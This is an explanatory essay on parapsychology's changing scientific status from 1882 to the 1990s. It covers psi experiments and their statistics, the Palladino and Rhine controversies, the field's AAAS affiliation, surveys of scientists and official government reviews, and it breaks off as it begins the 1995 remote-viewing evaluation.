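# Parapsychology's Changing Scientific Status in the Twentieth Century, and What It Teaches About Judging Hard-to-Test Claims

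## What parapsychologists claim and how they test it

Parapsychology is the experimental study of claimed abilities such as telepathy and precognition. During the twentieth century it gained a university laboratory, its own journals and affiliate status in the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the main general scientific society in the United States. Most scientists never accepted its findings. Those who did were often trained researchers using ordinary statistics. The two sides argued for decades about whether the results came from chance or fraud, whether they could be repeated, and what counts as science. Much of that argument applies to any claim that is hard to test.

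### The claimed abilities

Researchers use *psi* as the collective name for these abilities. The British psychologist Robert Thouless first used the word in print in 1942. The social psychologist Daryl Bem and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton gave what became a standard definition in *Does Psi Exist?* (1994), applying the word to transfers of information or energy that no known physical or biological mechanism explains. They called the term "purely descriptive", so a critic can use it without believing that psi exists.

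Psi has two branches. Extrasensory perception (ESP) is claimed knowledge gained without the known senses. It is called telepathy if the knowledge comes from another person's mind, clairvoyance if it comes from a hidden object or a distant event, and precognition if it comes from a future event that nobody could have inferred. Psychokinesis (PK) is claimed influence of the mind on physical events without bodily contact, such as willing a die to land on six. The Parapsychological Association, the field's international professional body, also lists hauntings, near-death experiences and reincarnation as topics people associate with the subject, but these played little part in the laboratory dispute.

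The Parapsychological Association's *Technical Note* (2011) warns that labels such as telepathy describe the situations in which people observe the effects better than they describe the effects themselves. Suppose a sender looks at a picture and a receiver in another room identifies it. Parapsychologists call this a telepathy experiment because it has a sender, but the receiver may instead have perceived the picture directly, or foreseen the moment at the end of the session when the experimenter reveals the answer.

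A researcher can run a good ESP experiment without expecting to find psi. The Parapsychological Association officially endorses no belief beyond the value of rigorous inquiry, and it says that some of its members suspect psi will turn out to be an artefact, a by-product of the way researchers run their experiments. However, James Alcock, a psychologist at York University in Toronto and a long-standing critic, wrote in a 2003 article, *Give the Null Hypothesis a Chance*, that most parapsychologists start from the view that at least some psychic experiences are real. Writers on the subject usually call people "proponents" if they hold that the experiments show psi, and "critics" or "sceptics" if they hold that the experiments do not.

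### Four kinds of experiment

In nearly all the experiments, a random process selects a target, and the subject tries to identify or influence it. The experimenter then compares the hit rate with chance expectation. The hit rate is the share of attempts that succeed (hits), and chance expectation is the share that would succeed by luck on average.

Card guessing is the oldest of the four most important designs, and J. B. Rhine made it famous at Duke University in the 1930s. The subject tries to name the order of a pack of 25 cards, made up of five cards for each of five symbols. Chance alone gives an average of five correct answers per pack, or 20 per cent.

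Tests of psychokinesis began with dice and later moved to electronic random number generators, according to the Psi Encyclopedia, a reference work of the Society for Psychical Research in London. These generators produce numbers from a physical process such as radioactive decay or electrical noise. The subject tries to will the output in one direction, and the experimenter looks for a slight shift over a long series of numbers.

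In a ganzfeld (German for "whole field") experiment, a receiver sits in mild sensory isolation, with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes, red light, and white noise playing through headphones. For about half an hour the receiver describes whatever comes to mind, while a sender elsewhere concentrates on a randomly selected picture or film clip. The receiver then sees four pictures or clips, including the one the sender saw, and picks the one that best fits the description. Guessing alone would be right 25 per cent of the time on average.

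In the last design, the computer chooses the target after the subject has answered. Bem (2011), in *Feeling the Future*, asked students which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the picture and its position only after each answer. Guessing succeeds half the time.

In each design, the chance hit rate depends on how the target is selected and not on the subject's guesses, because people do not guess at random. Bem and Honorton noted that ganzfeld receivers often report images of water and rarely report sexual ones. If the selection procedure happens to favour a clip of a tidal wave, receivers will score above the 25 per cent expected by chance without any psi.

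### What 33 hits in 100 would mean

In her review of the field's methods, *Replication and Meta-Analysis in Parapsychology* (1991), the statistician Jessica Utts imagines a professor who tests 100 people, each with a one in four chance of success, and 33 succeed. If these were 100 ganzfeld sessions, we would expect 25 hits by chance, and the question is whether 33 is impressive.

That depends on how far the number of hits usually strays from 25 by chance. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread, is the square root of 100 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 4.33 hits. The result is eight hits above expectation, so its z score (the distance in standard deviations) is 8 ÷ 4.33, or about 1.85. The bell-shaped normal curve approximates the probability of a result at least that high. Because hits come only in whole numbers, the approximation works better if one measures from 32.5, which gives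 a z score of 1.73. About 4 per cent of the area under the curve lies beyond that point, and Utts gives the same figure.

This 0.04 is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance is at work. If a thousand laboratories ran the experiment with flawless controls in a world without psi, about forty would get 33 hits or more. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this one just qualifies. The calculation counts only high scores because the psi hypothesis predicts them. Counting equally extreme low scores as well would roughly double the p-value, and the result would no longer be significant.

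A p-value of 0.04 is calculated by assuming that only chance is at work, so it is not a 4 per cent probability that the result was luck, and it does not imply a 96 per cent probability of psi. Those probabilities depend on how plausible psi was beforehand. A low p-value also does not identify a cause. The economist Francis Edgeworth, who analysed early telepathy experiments in the 1880s, already recognised this. Utts quotes him as saying that probability theory could not settle whether the cause was "vulgar illusion or extraordinary law".

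The number is also correct only if the professor fixed the total of 100 sessions in advance. Someone who looks at the results along the way and adds sessions after a near miss has more chances to succeed by luck. Bierman, Spottiswoode and Bijl (2016), in *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis*, examined 78 ganzfeld studies and judged that only about 45 per cent had sample sizes that looked planned, such as 20 or 30.

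The effect size measures how large the departure from chance is, whatever its probability. Bierman and colleagues divide the z score by the square root of the number of sessions, here 1.85 ÷ 10, or about 0.18. Many authors prefer Cohen's h, which is 2 × (arcsin √0.33 − arcsin √0.25), with the angles in radians, and also comes to 0.18. Equal gaps between percentages are not equally easy to detect, so the arcsine converts the percentages to a scale on which they are.

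The example shows why readers need both the p-value and the effect size. Nine hits in 28 sessions is almost the same hit rate, 32 per cent, but luck alone does at least that well about a quarter of the time. With a hit rate of 33 per cent over a thousand sessions, the p-value falls below one in a million, although the effect size is unchanged.

An effect of 0.18 is small but not necessarily trivial. Bem and Honorton pointed to a trial of aspirin against heart attacks, with more than 22,000 participants, that investigators stopped early because the benefit was so clear, even though its h was only 0.068. The comparison is fair about size but less helpful about causes, because random assignment to aspirin or placebo left little else that could differ between the groups in that trial.

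In the ganzfeld, ordinary clues can raise the hit rate as telepathy would. Suppose that in 11 of 100 sessions the receiver recognises the target from a clue such as a fingerprint on the picture the sender handled, and guesses in the other 89. The expected total is 11 plus a quarter of 89, or just over 33 hits. Telepathy that worked in 11 sessions and failed in the rest would give the same total. The estimate is also imprecise, because 33 hits in 100 sessions are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 24 to 42 per cent.

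Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The professor needs at least 33 hits in 100 sessions for a significant result. Even if psi were real and the true hit rate were 33 per cent, nearly half of such experiments would fall short of 33 hits.

Smaller experiments are much less likely to detect a real effect. Utts found that half the ganzfeld studies in a collection from the 1970s and early 1980s had 28 sessions or fewer. A study with 28 sessions needs 12 hits for significance, but a true hit rate of 33 per cent produces about nine on average. She calculated that such a study would have a power of 0.181, meaning an 18.1 per cent chance of reaching significance. Reaching the usual target of 0.80 would take about 190 sessions. Tressoldi and Storm (2024), a pooled analysis in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, recommended at least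 245 sessions for the somewhat weaker average effect that it found. The studies it pooled averaged 43 sessions.

Proponents reasonably conclude from this that a string of failures in small studies is weak evidence against psi. But power is calculated for an assumed effect, so low power is not evidence that the effect exists. Low power also inflates the results of successful studies. A 28-session study can reach significance only with a hit rate of 43 per cent or more, so if the true rate is 33 per cent, every significant study of that size must exaggerate it.

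### Why such claims are hard to test

The supposed effects are hard to test, first because they are small. Reliably detecting an excess of eight hits per hundred takes hundreds of sessions, and a minor fault in the procedure can produce an excess just as big. The effects are also irregular, since some experimenters report them and others using much the same method do not. Thomas Rabeyron, a French psychologist who takes the existence of psi seriously, wrote in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* (2020) that the effects tend to fade when researchers repeat an experiment. Critics would expect results produced by luck or error to fade in the same way.

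Nobody has an accepted account of how psi would work. Bem conceded that this justifies demanding unusually strong evidence, but he denied that it justifies dismissing the evidence unseen, since scientists have often discovered a phenomenon long before they could explain it. His point about discovery seems right, but the missing mechanism is a bigger problem for designing experiments. A researcher who studies hearing can plug the subject's ears and check that performance collapses. Parapsychologists have no equivalent way to block psi. Proponents generally say that distance does not weaken it and that it can run backwards in time. As Alcock complained, this leaves no condition in which an experimenter can be sure that psi is absent, and so no proper comparison.

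Parapsychologists define psi by exclusion. Telepathy, for example, is communication between minds that no ordinary channel accounts for. If the sender turns out to have signalled with a silent dog whistle that the receiver could hear, to use Alcock's example, it was not telepathy. To establish psi, an experimenter therefore has to rule out every ordinary explanation, including any that nobody has thought of yet. Alcock calls the word "just a label". Proponents can fairly answer that each experiment still tests a definite claim, that hits will exceed a stated chance figure once the experimenter has closed certain channels. But closing those channels is not enough to show that psi caused the result.

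Even someone willing to take that step does not know which kind of psi to infer. Bem set out four readings of a high score in his curtain experiment:

- The subject perceived the future.
- The subject used clairvoyance to read an answer already fixed inside the computer. This is possible if the computer generates its numbers by formula, because the starting value determines the whole series.
- The subject influenced the generator by psychokinesis. A generator that relies on a physical process rules out clairvoyance, since the next number does not yet exist, but it gives the mind something to push.
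- The "random" sequence contained patterns that happened to match the subject's habits of guessing.

Bem used both types of generator and argued that precognition was the only kind of psi that fitted all his results. Rabeyron is more pessimistic, arguing that if minds can act on distant events, the experimenter's mind might be producing the scores, and no experimental design could rule this out. But only the fourth reading explains the results without psi, so it is the one that matters for deciding whether psi exists at all.

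### Three separate questions

Disputes about parapsychology tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether psi exists. The second is whether parapsychology is a science, which depends on how its practitioners work and not on whether psi exists. The third is whether the existence of psi is still an open question, meaning that scientists are willing to change their minds in response to new evidence and have good reason to be.

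Some people judge whether psi exists separately from whether parapsychology is scientific. Alcock has found no evidence that persuades him psi exists, yet he told sceptical readers that the research-minded parapsychologists he was reviewing belonged in "the scientific camp". Rabeyron is prepared to suppose that psi is real, but argues that, if it is, the standard experimental method cannot yield reliable knowledge of it.

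Bem and Honorton cited a survey in which one of 64 introductory psychology textbooks mentioned the ganzfeld procedure. Parapsychologists had by then been using it for almost twenty years. The survey is good evidence that textbook authors did not regard psi as an open question, but it has no bearing on whether a receiver can pick up a picture from another room.

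## How scientists regarded the field from 1882 to 2000

The textbook count that Bem and Honorton cited measured one aspect of parapsychology's standing at one moment. A history of the field's standing over a century should also cover where its researchers could hold posts, which societies admitted them, what other scientists thought of the subject, and whether journals and funders would accept its work. These did not rise and fall together. Parapsychology's biggest institutional success came in 1969, when most psychologists were still unconvinced, and much of its money over the next quarter of a century came from military and intelligence agencies that kept most of the results secret. Much of the history comes from people on both sides who had a stake in the outcome.

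### Psychical research among the first psychologists

The Society for Psychical Research began in London in 1882, with the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick as its first president. Its members investigated telepathy, apparitions and spiritualist mediums, who claimed to contact the dead or to move objects without touching them. Experimental psychology was nearly as new, as Wilhelm Wundt had set up his laboratory in Leipzig only three years earlier. According to *A tale of two congresses* (Taves, 2014), most people who attended the early psychology congresses had trained in other fields, such as philosophy or medicine.

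Psychical researchers helped to organise the international psychology congresses, the first of which met in Paris in 1889. Sommer (2012), in *Psychical research and the origins of American psychology*, credits them with some lasting work, including early use of random selection in experiments, the first experiments on eyewitness testimony, and large surveys suggesting that healthy people sometimes hallucinate. They did this work while looking for telepathy and ghosts, but it is valuable whether or not either exists.

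Their most important American supporter was William James, the Harvard professor who founded academic psychology in the United States. James helped start the American Society for Psychical Research in 1884 and was president of the British society in 1894 and 1895. He wrote in the *Psychological Review* that the evidence for most psychic phenomena was "good enough to hang a man twenty times over".

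Several leading psychologists thought James was endangering the profession. Joseph Jastrow, who wrote popular books and articles on the new science, later recalled that in many circles "psychologist" had meant "spook hunter". James McKeen Cattell, the editor of *Science*, explained that he attacked James only because the psychical researchers were "doing much to injure psychology", though he may well have thought the evidence was poor too.

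The dispute over psychical research came into the open at the Paris congress of 1900. One morning, leaders of the French spiritist movement, which taught that the living could talk to the dead, dominated a session, and five of the six papers in that day's general session concerned psychical research. Oskar Vogt, a German psychiatrist due to chair a later session, prepared a speech against the spiritists, and the delegates argued over whether to exclude them from future congresses. At the same meeting, the Polish psychologist Julian Ochorowicz proposed an institute for studying mediums. Its backers disagreed about the name. Some wanted *psychique*, to attract the public and its money, and others wanted *psychologique*, to reassure scientists. They settled on *psychologique*, and psychical phenomena became one of the institute's four subjects.

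Sidgwick died in 1900, and Frederic Myers, the society's most energetic speaker at these meetings, died the next year. Psychical research had little presence at the Rome congress of 1905. For the Geneva congress of 1909, the Swiss psychologist Théodore Flournoy invited five scholars with a reputation for impartiality to discuss mediums said to move objects. Four refused, saying that a congress should not judge phenomena that nobody could reproduce. This was a good objection to the evidence, and they made it twenty years before the card experiments at Duke.

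Taves compares this with the reception of the psychology of religion, which the Geneva delegates also argued about heatedly but which survived as a small, legitimate speciality. In her account, it survived because psychologists of religion agreed to study people's reports of religious experience and leave the existence of God to philosophers. Most psychical researchers would not accept a similar limit, because they wanted to know whether messages had really come from the dead. Psychologists could study reports of seeing a ghost as long as they did not ask whether there had been one. The comparison suggests that psychologists objected to claims that supernatural events had really happened, rather than to every subject that sounded supernatural.

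### Boundary-work and the exposure of Palladino

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave the name *boundary-work* to scientists' efforts to present an activity as inside or outside science. He studied how scientists drew this line in public when they stood to gain something, such as authority, money or freedom from interference. Philosophers, by contrast, had long looked for a rule that would separate science from non-science. Gieryn found that scientists drew the line differently depending on the rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he contrasted it with religion, and that it was theoretical when he contrasted it with engineering. Calling an argument boundary-work describes its purpose, but the line it draws may still be in the right place.

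Sommer applies the idea to Hugo Münsterberg, a student of Wundt whom James had brought to Harvard to run its psychology laboratory. While still in Germany, Münsterberg had criticised scientists for saying that psychic phenomena lacked sufficient confirmation instead of calling them impossible. He later wrote that he had never attended a séance. James once invited him to observe Leonora Piper, a medium James had studied for years. By James's account, Münsterberg replied that if he got such results he would know that someone had hypnotised him, a line of reasoning that let no observation change his mind.

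The most famous medium of the period was Eusapia Palladino, a Neapolitan known for séances in which tables rose and curtains billowed in the dark. Her own supporters said that she cheated whenever she could, but maintained that some of what happened under well-controlled conditions was genuine. In 1908 three British investigators with a record of exposing fraudulent mediums held eleven sittings with her in Naples and came to the same view. One of them, the journalist Hereward Carrington, took her to the United States the following year and invited scientists and newspapers to watch.

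Münsterberg attended two sittings in December 1909 and described them in a popular magazine. While he and another sitter held Palladino's hands and feet, he wrote, a table behind her began to scrape the floor, and then she screamed. A man had crept under the curtain and found that she had slipped her foot out of its shoe and was reaching backwards with her toes. Münsterberg called her greatest wonders "absolutely nothing but fraud and humbug". Newspapers across the country repeated his verdict.

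Münsterberg's account was unreliable in several respects. He implied that the man on the floor was acting on his advice, but James wrote that the man was a paying guest and that Münsterberg learned what had happened only after the sitting. Sommer examined the published minutes, which show that the sitting continued for 17 minutes after the scream, that Palladino had also cried out earlier that evening, and that Münsterberg and his friend both reported having her under control at the crucial moment. Carrington accused him of lying, because Münsterberg had told the stenographer at the time that the phenomena were of great interest.

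But Carrington, who published the minutes, had organised the tour and had good reason to protect it. James, who called the article the work of a buffoon, did not dispute that the man had caught her foot. If the man spoke up only afterwards, as James said, that would explain why the minutes do not mention it. The following April, at sittings in New York, two men hid beneath the sitters' chairs and reported seeing her lift the table with her foot. So she was cheating, much as Münsterberg said, and the controls that he and others had vouched for had failed. But his conclusion went too far, because catching a trick at one sitting does not explain what happened at all the others, though it is a fair reason to trust them less.

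Sommer argues that American psychologists gained from the episode whether or not Palladino was a fraud. They disagreed about methods and theories and often disliked one another, but they could unite against psychical research, and rejecting it helped give them an identity as scientists. Historians of psychology then repeated the story as a victory for science. Sommer makes a strong case that Münsterberg had made up his mind before he sat with Palladino, and that newspapers treated a magazine article as the finding of a discipline. This helps explain why psychologists excluded the subject so early and so completely. It is much weaker evidence that they were wrong to, since James himself found the phenomena exasperating and wrote that if Palladino's performance was not fraud simulating reality, it was "reality simulating fraud".

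### Rhine's laboratory at Duke

The psychologist William McDougall used his standing to bring psychical research back into a university. A former head of psychology at Harvard, he moved to Duke University in North Carolina in the 1920s and supported Rhine, who had trained as a botanist. In his foreword to Rhine's *Extra-Sensory Perception* (1934), McDougall called the book the first fruit of a policy of "naturalization", meaning the establishment of psychical research within universities. The *Journal of Parapsychology* began in 1937, with McDougall and Rhine as editors.

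Rhine introduced a new method, replacing mediums in dark rooms with students, cards and a chance score that anyone could calculate. Sommer (2020) points out in *Parapsychologie and Parapsychology* that Rhine also benefited from a reaction against behaviourism, the dominant school in American psychology, whose followers wanted psychologists to study behaviour and stop talking about minds. Many scientists thought this went too far, and Rhine's work appealed to them. Sommer was writing in the Parapsychological Association's own bulletin, but the point does not favour the field, because it implies that scientists welcomed Rhine partly for reasons other than his card scores.

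American psychologists were largely hostile to Rhine's results. In the spring of 1938, the eastern branch of the American Psychological Association met in New York and heard three papers on Rhine, all critical, according to Time's *Battle on Rhine*. Steuart Henderson Britt of George Washington University held up a pack of the printed ESP cards and named 24 out of 25 from the back, because the heavy printing showed through. Frederick Lund of Temple University had tested 596 students with the cards out of sight and reach and found no high scorers. Hyman Rogosin of New York accused Rhine of selecting his data, and added that McDougall had once belonged to a "dubious" society for psychic research. About 200 psychologists applauded Rogosin loudly, while half a dozen stood up to defend ESP.

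Britt and Lund offered evidence, and Rhine could answer their objections only with better experiments. Rogosin's remark about McDougall was an older kind of boundary-work. Both kinds of criticism appeared at the same meeting, and often in the same speech, so it is hard to say how much of the hostility came from each.

In September 1938 the American Psychological Association gave ESP research a session at its annual convention in Columbus, Ohio, where Rhine and his allies debated methods with their critics. By then the dispute was already shifting from Rhine's statistics to whether his procedures were sloppy. Proponents remembered holding their own, but Time's *Unconscious Whispering* reported that most American psychologists considered his findings worthless.

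Rhine eventually moved his laboratory out of Duke's psychology department. This gave him independence, but Hess (1992) notes in *Disciplining Heterodoxy, Circumventing Discipline* that it also lost him the chance to set up regular graduate training. A field without its own doctoral students has to recruit people whose teachers disapprove of it, and parapsychology never really solved this problem. It came closest in Germany, where the psychologist Hans Bender, who ran a private research institute, obtained a chair in "border areas of psychology" at the University of Freiburg in 1954.

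Rhine's kind of evidence sometimes persuaded people outside psychology, including the British mathematician Alan Turing. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he described a test in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Extrasensory perception was the last of nine objections he considered to the idea that machines can think. If the questioner asked both to name the suits of 400 hidden playing cards, and the person got 130 right while the machine got 104, close to the 100 expected by chance, the questioner could tell them apart. To prevent this, Turing suggested putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room".

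Turing openly disliked the idea of telepathy, but he wrote that "the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, is overwhelming". He cited no experiments, though he probably had in mind those of the British mathematician Samuel Soal. Later analysts found signs of tampering in Soal's records, but Turing had no way of knowing what was wrong with the numbers. His remark is a clear case of a first-rate scientist with no prior sympathy for psi accepting it because of published results. It had no visible effect on the field's standing.

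### How the AAAS came to admit the field

In 1957, at a workshop in Durham, North Carolina, Rhine proposed a professional society for parapsychologists, which became the Parapsychological Association. Within a few years its officers were trying to affiliate it with the AAAS. The fullest account is by Douglas Dean, a chemist who wrote most of the applications. His report, published in *The PA-AAAS Issue* (2016) of the association's bulletin, *Mindfield*, tells the story as a triumph, but it is detailed, and Dean was present for the final vote.

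The Parapsychological Association's first application to join the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) failed in 1963. In 1967 an AAAS committee recommended accepting a second application, saying it wanted to encourage scientific research in parapsychology without implying that anyone had proved ESP. The board of directors then prevented a vote by the Council, the larger body that had the final say. In 1968 the first committee to consider a third application rejected it, although the AAAS president, Walter Orr Roberts, spoke in its favor.

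For the fourth application, in 1969, Dean sent each of twelve committee members about four and a half pounds of paper. The parcels contained recent experiments, a list of some fifty master's and doctoral theses from universities around the world, and a membership list showing that two-thirds of the association's members had doctorates. The biophysicist R. A. McConnell, the association's first president, had already mailed literature on parapsychology to all 530 or so Council delegates. This time both the committee and the board approved the application.

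The Council took up the application in Boston on 30 December 1969. One delegate objected that parapsychology was a "null science" because its phenomena did not exist. The chairman, Bentley Glass, replied that the committee had concluded, after long consideration, that the association was studying controversial or non-existent phenomena but used scientific methods and admitted critics as members. The anthropologist Margaret Mead reminded the delegates that they had spent ten years arguing over which societies used scientific method. She said that parapsychologists used statistics and double-blind controls, and that the history of science was full of people investigating things the establishment did not believe in. Dean estimated the show of hands at 160 to 180 in favour and 30 to 35 against.

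The delegates answered only one of the three questions in the previous section, whether parapsychologists worked as scientists. They did not vote that psi was real, and Glass's summary made it easy to vote yes while thinking that it was not. Dean's parcels contained many new experiments, but he mentions no particular result that changed anyone's mind between the defeat in 1968 and the victory in 1969. He describes persistence, careful lobbying, and sympathetic people in influential positions. Mead spoke after the committee and the board had both agreed, so her speech probably increased the majority more than it created it.

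Affiliation with the AAAS let parapsychologists speak at eight of its annual meetings between 1970 and 1993, starting with a session in Chicago that drew about 250 people. Some members of the Parapsychological Association had doubts about joining, and a few weeks after the vote, two of the seven members of its council proposed resigning from the AAAS. Dean was shocked and attributed the proposal to the strangeness of being suddenly welcome after years of ridicule.

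### Wheeler's campaign to reverse the vote

The most serious attempt to reverse the decision came from John Archibald Wheeler, a leading theoretical physicist who had worked on nuclear fission with Niels Bohr and popularized the term "black hole". Parapsychologists had irritated him by citing his views on quantum theory in support of their own. In January 1979 he went to the AAAS meeting in Houston to explain that an observation in quantum mechanics does not require a conscious mind, and found that he was sharing the session with three psi researchers.

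Wheeler added two appendices to his paper, with headings such as "Drive the Pseudos Out of the Workshop of Science", and The New York Review of Books printed them in May 1979 with an introduction by Martin Gardner, a well-known critic of parapsychology. Wheeler said that he had opposed the Parapsychological Association's admission in 1969, when he sat on the AAAS board, and that the Council should reverse it now that the "decade of permissiveness" was over. He objected to the words "AAAS affiliate" on appeals for money, but he did not want to stop anyone from doing the research, publishing it or raising money for it. He estimated that American spending was between $1 million and $20 million a year, based on a guess that there were about 200 active researchers.

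Wheeler's best argument was that parapsychology had no firm findings, while every real science has hundreds. He wanted the AAAS to ask it for one, two or three "battle-tested" findings as a condition of membership. He also quoted the chemist Irving Langmuir's list of symptoms of "pathological science". Demanding results is a fair way to judge a claim, but it would need some care as a rule for admitting societies. The Council had been asked to judge how parapsychologists worked, and a young science might have sound methods but no firm results yet. Parapsychology was nearly a century old, however, and Wheeler could reasonably say that it had had time to produce some.

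Wheeler damaged his own case in the discussion afterwards. Annalisa Ventola, the Parapsychological Association's executive director, recounts in *Mindfield* that when asked to be more specific, he accused Rhine of falsifying an experiment fifty years earlier, one unconnected with psi, and said he had a witness. The witness denied it, and *Science* published Wheeler's retraction.

In response, the AAAS Council adopted rules in January 1980 that made affiliates harder to expel, although no new evidence had emerged for either side. Expulsion would now take a two-thirds vote of the relevant section committee and then the same majority of the Council. The incoming president, the economist Kenneth Boulding, said publicly that he favoured keeping the parapsychologists in. Neither of Wheeler's proposals, a vote to expel and a test of findings, was carried out, and the association was still an affiliate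 forty years later.

### What scientists told pollsters

The affiliation vote reflected the views of a few hundred delegates. Surveys measured wider opinion, and Mahlon Wagner and Mary Monnet summarised several of them before adding their own in Zetetic Scholar (1979), a journal whose editor wanted proponents and critics to argue with each other in print. The percentages in the table are for people who called ESP either an established fact or a likely possibility.

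| Survey | Who replied | Number of replies | Favourable to ESP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and Clark, 1938 | American psychologists | 352 of 603 | 8% |
| Warner, 1952 | American psychologists | 349 of 515 | 17% |
| Evans, 1973 | Readers of *New Scientist* | 1,416, from about 71,000 copies sold | 67% |
| Wagner and Monnet, 1979 | Professors at 120 US colleges and universities | More than 1,100, about half of those asked | 34% of psychologists, 55% of natural scientists |
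| McClenon, 1982 | Members of the AAAS Council and of several section committees | More than 300 | Under 30% |

The highest figure, from the *New Scientist* questionnaire, is the least reliable. Only about 2 per cent of the possible readers returned it, and people who find telepathy exciting were surely more likely to do so. Half of the believers said that their opinion came from personal experience. The two early surveys of psychologists had much better response rates, 58 and 68 per cent, and used the same categories. From the first survey to the second, favourable opinion doubled while unfavourable opinion only fell from 50 to 49 per cent, so the new supporters seem to have come from the undecided.

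Calling some of these answers "favourable" is also generous, because a professor who ticks "likely possibility" may mean little more than having an open mind. In three student surveys that Wagner and Monnet mention, the average answer was 12 on a scale from 0 (complete disbelief) to 20 (complete belief). That is two points on the believing side of neutral, which a report could describe as either belief or indifference.

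In both 1938 and 1952, 89 per cent of the psychologists said that investigating ESP was a legitimate scientific undertaking. Hardly any of them believed in ESP in 1938, so most must have thought it was proper to study something that probably did not exist. The AAAS Council took the same position in 1969. In the sociologist James McClenon's survey of AAAS leaders, 69 per cent agreed that the research was legitimate. Ventola cites this figure and concludes that expulsion from the AAAS was improbable in the early 1980s. That seems right, given the two-thirds rule, although most of the same leaders were not persuaded that ESP exists.

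Psychologists were consistently more sceptical than other academics. Bem and Honorton report that in Wagner and Monnet's survey, 66 per cent of other social scientists and 77 per cent of professors in the arts, humanities and education were favourable towards ESP, against 34 per cent of psychologists. Another 34 per cent of psychologists called ESP impossible, compared with only 2 per cent of all other respondents. Sommer's account of psychology's early struggles offers one explanation. Bem and Honorton, who were proponents, suggested a more flattering one, that psychologists know more than physicists or historians do about how such experiments go wrong and about the mistakes people make when judging coincidences in their own lives.

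By their own account, psychologists based their opinions of ESP partly on evidence. According to Wagner and Monnet, those who rejected ESP in the early surveys mainly cited *a priori* grounds (what they already believed about the world) and experiments reported in journals, while those who favoured it credited books by Rhine and others. But an experiment that Wagner and Monnet describe suggests that prior beliefs also affect how psychologists judge a study. Goodstein and Brazis sent 1,000 psychologists a summary of an astrology study, half with positive results and half with negative results. Those who read the negative version rated the study as better designed and more valid. Only 282 replied, and some of the difference is defensible, because a surprising result is itself a reason to suspect a hidden flaw. But the recipients were rating the design, and in principle the outcome should not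 have affected that rating.

### Journals, posts and money

*Science* carried news of parapsychology from 1937, when it announced Rhine's new journal, but it was much less willing to publish the experiments. By Ventola's count, it printed two in the 1950s and 1960s, one with negative and one with positive findings, neither by parapsychologists. In 1955 it gave nine pages to the chemist George Price, who argued that fraud was a likelier explanation than ESP for the best results. Rhine, who was given four pages to reply, was pleased, because he thought that in America a revolutionary finding had to be "cuffed and kicked through the entrance". Price apologised to Rhine and Soal in the same journal in 1972.

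Proponents disagree about how unfairly editors treated them. Ventola looked for systematic bias at the AAAS and in *Science* and found none, though she says she chose to take a positive line. The anthropologist David Hess, who interviewed American parapsychologists around 1990, says cases of apparent bias by mainstream journals are too common to discuss in detail. He also describes how researchers could be shut out without malice. When mainstream editors turned down their papers, they published in parapsychology journals, and editors could then say that such papers belonged there.

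Hess spoke with twenty researchers at a Parapsychological Association meeting, and thirteen told him they had faced some form of prejudice because of their interest in psi. One had applied for a federal grant and received reviewers' comments that were nearly all damning. She later met a reviewer whose favourable report the agency had left out. Another had become a full professor at 35 and headed a university, but in a country outside the West and with a reputation earned in other work. Hess did not set out to measure how common discrimination was. His informants were describing their own setbacks, and most people who apply for grants in any field are refused. Still, an adviser's warning would be enough to put off a young psychologist, even without proof of discrimination.

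Private donors made up for some of this. Rhine's laboratory lived partly on gifts, and the writer Arthur Koestler, who died in 1983, left money for a chair of parapsychology that the University of Edinburgh filled in 1985. However, Hess notes that Clark, Stanford and Harvard had all accepted bequests for psychical research earlier in the century and often left them unspent or used them for something else. By the 1980s several American laboratories had closed. Critics had also become better organised, founding the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal (CSICOP) in 1976, which published a magazine and campaigned against what its members considered pseudoscience.

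### Three official reviews

The US government became involved because the military and intelligence agencies wanted to know whether psychic abilities could be useful. In the mid-1980s the army asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to assess various techniques for improving human performance, from learning during sleep to ESP. The parapsychology chapter of the resulting book, *Enhancing Human Performance* (1988), mentions a vision of future soldiers who would read minds, levitate and walk through walls. The council's committee considered only evidence presented as scientific, and concluded that 130 years of research had provided "no scientific justification" for believing in parapsychological phenomena.

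Parapsychologists objected first to the choice of evaluators. In the *Reply to the National Research Council Study on Parapsychology* (1989), John Palmer, Charles Honorton and Jessica Utts pointed out that the two main evaluators, the psychologists Ray Hyman and James Alcock, were already publicly committed against psi and sat on CSICOP's executive council, and that nobody with a favourable or neutral view had balanced them. This is a fair complaint about how the Council chose its panel, but it does not affect whether the chapter's arguments are sound. Palmer, Honorton and Utts were hardly neutral either, and by the 1980s it would have been difficult to find anyone who knew the experiments well and had no opinion about them.

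Their complaint about scope is stronger. The evaluators had looked at four areas of research from the previous twenty years, which the reply put at less than a tenth of the systematic work since Rhine. That was too little to support a conclusion about 130 years. The 130-year figure is also odd, since the chapter dates the accumulation of reports from 1882, only 106 years before. The committee had also commissioned a background paper from Robert Rosenthal, a Harvard psychologist and an authority on combining the results of many studies. He and a colleague judged the ganzfeld experiments favourably, and parapsychologists said that the committee had tried to suppress this part of the paper. Despite these objections, Hess expected the report to hurt parapsychologists' funding.

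Claiborne Pell, a Rhode Island senator long interested in the paranormal, then asked for a more balanced look. In September 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's advisory body on science, brought parapsychologists, critics and outside experts together for a one-day workshop. In its 1989 report, the office did not try to settle whether psi exists. It noted that the field still met strong resistance from the scientific establishment, and said that the field deserved a fair hearing whether the result was positive, negative or somewhere in between. The office was more favourable to the field than the National Research Council had been, but it had consulted different people and addressed a different question, and the experiments had not changed in the meantime.

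The last review concerned a secret programme on *remote viewing*, in which a person tries to describe a distant place or a hidden picture. Since the early 1970s the CIA and then the military had paid for research into it and had employed remote viewers to gather intelligence, at a cost of about $20 million over about two decades. In 1995 Congress wanted the CIA to take over the programme, and the agency commissioned an evaluation from the American Institutes for Research, a private research organisation. The institutes chose Utts, who had worked with the programme's researchers, and Hyman to review the laboratory evidence.

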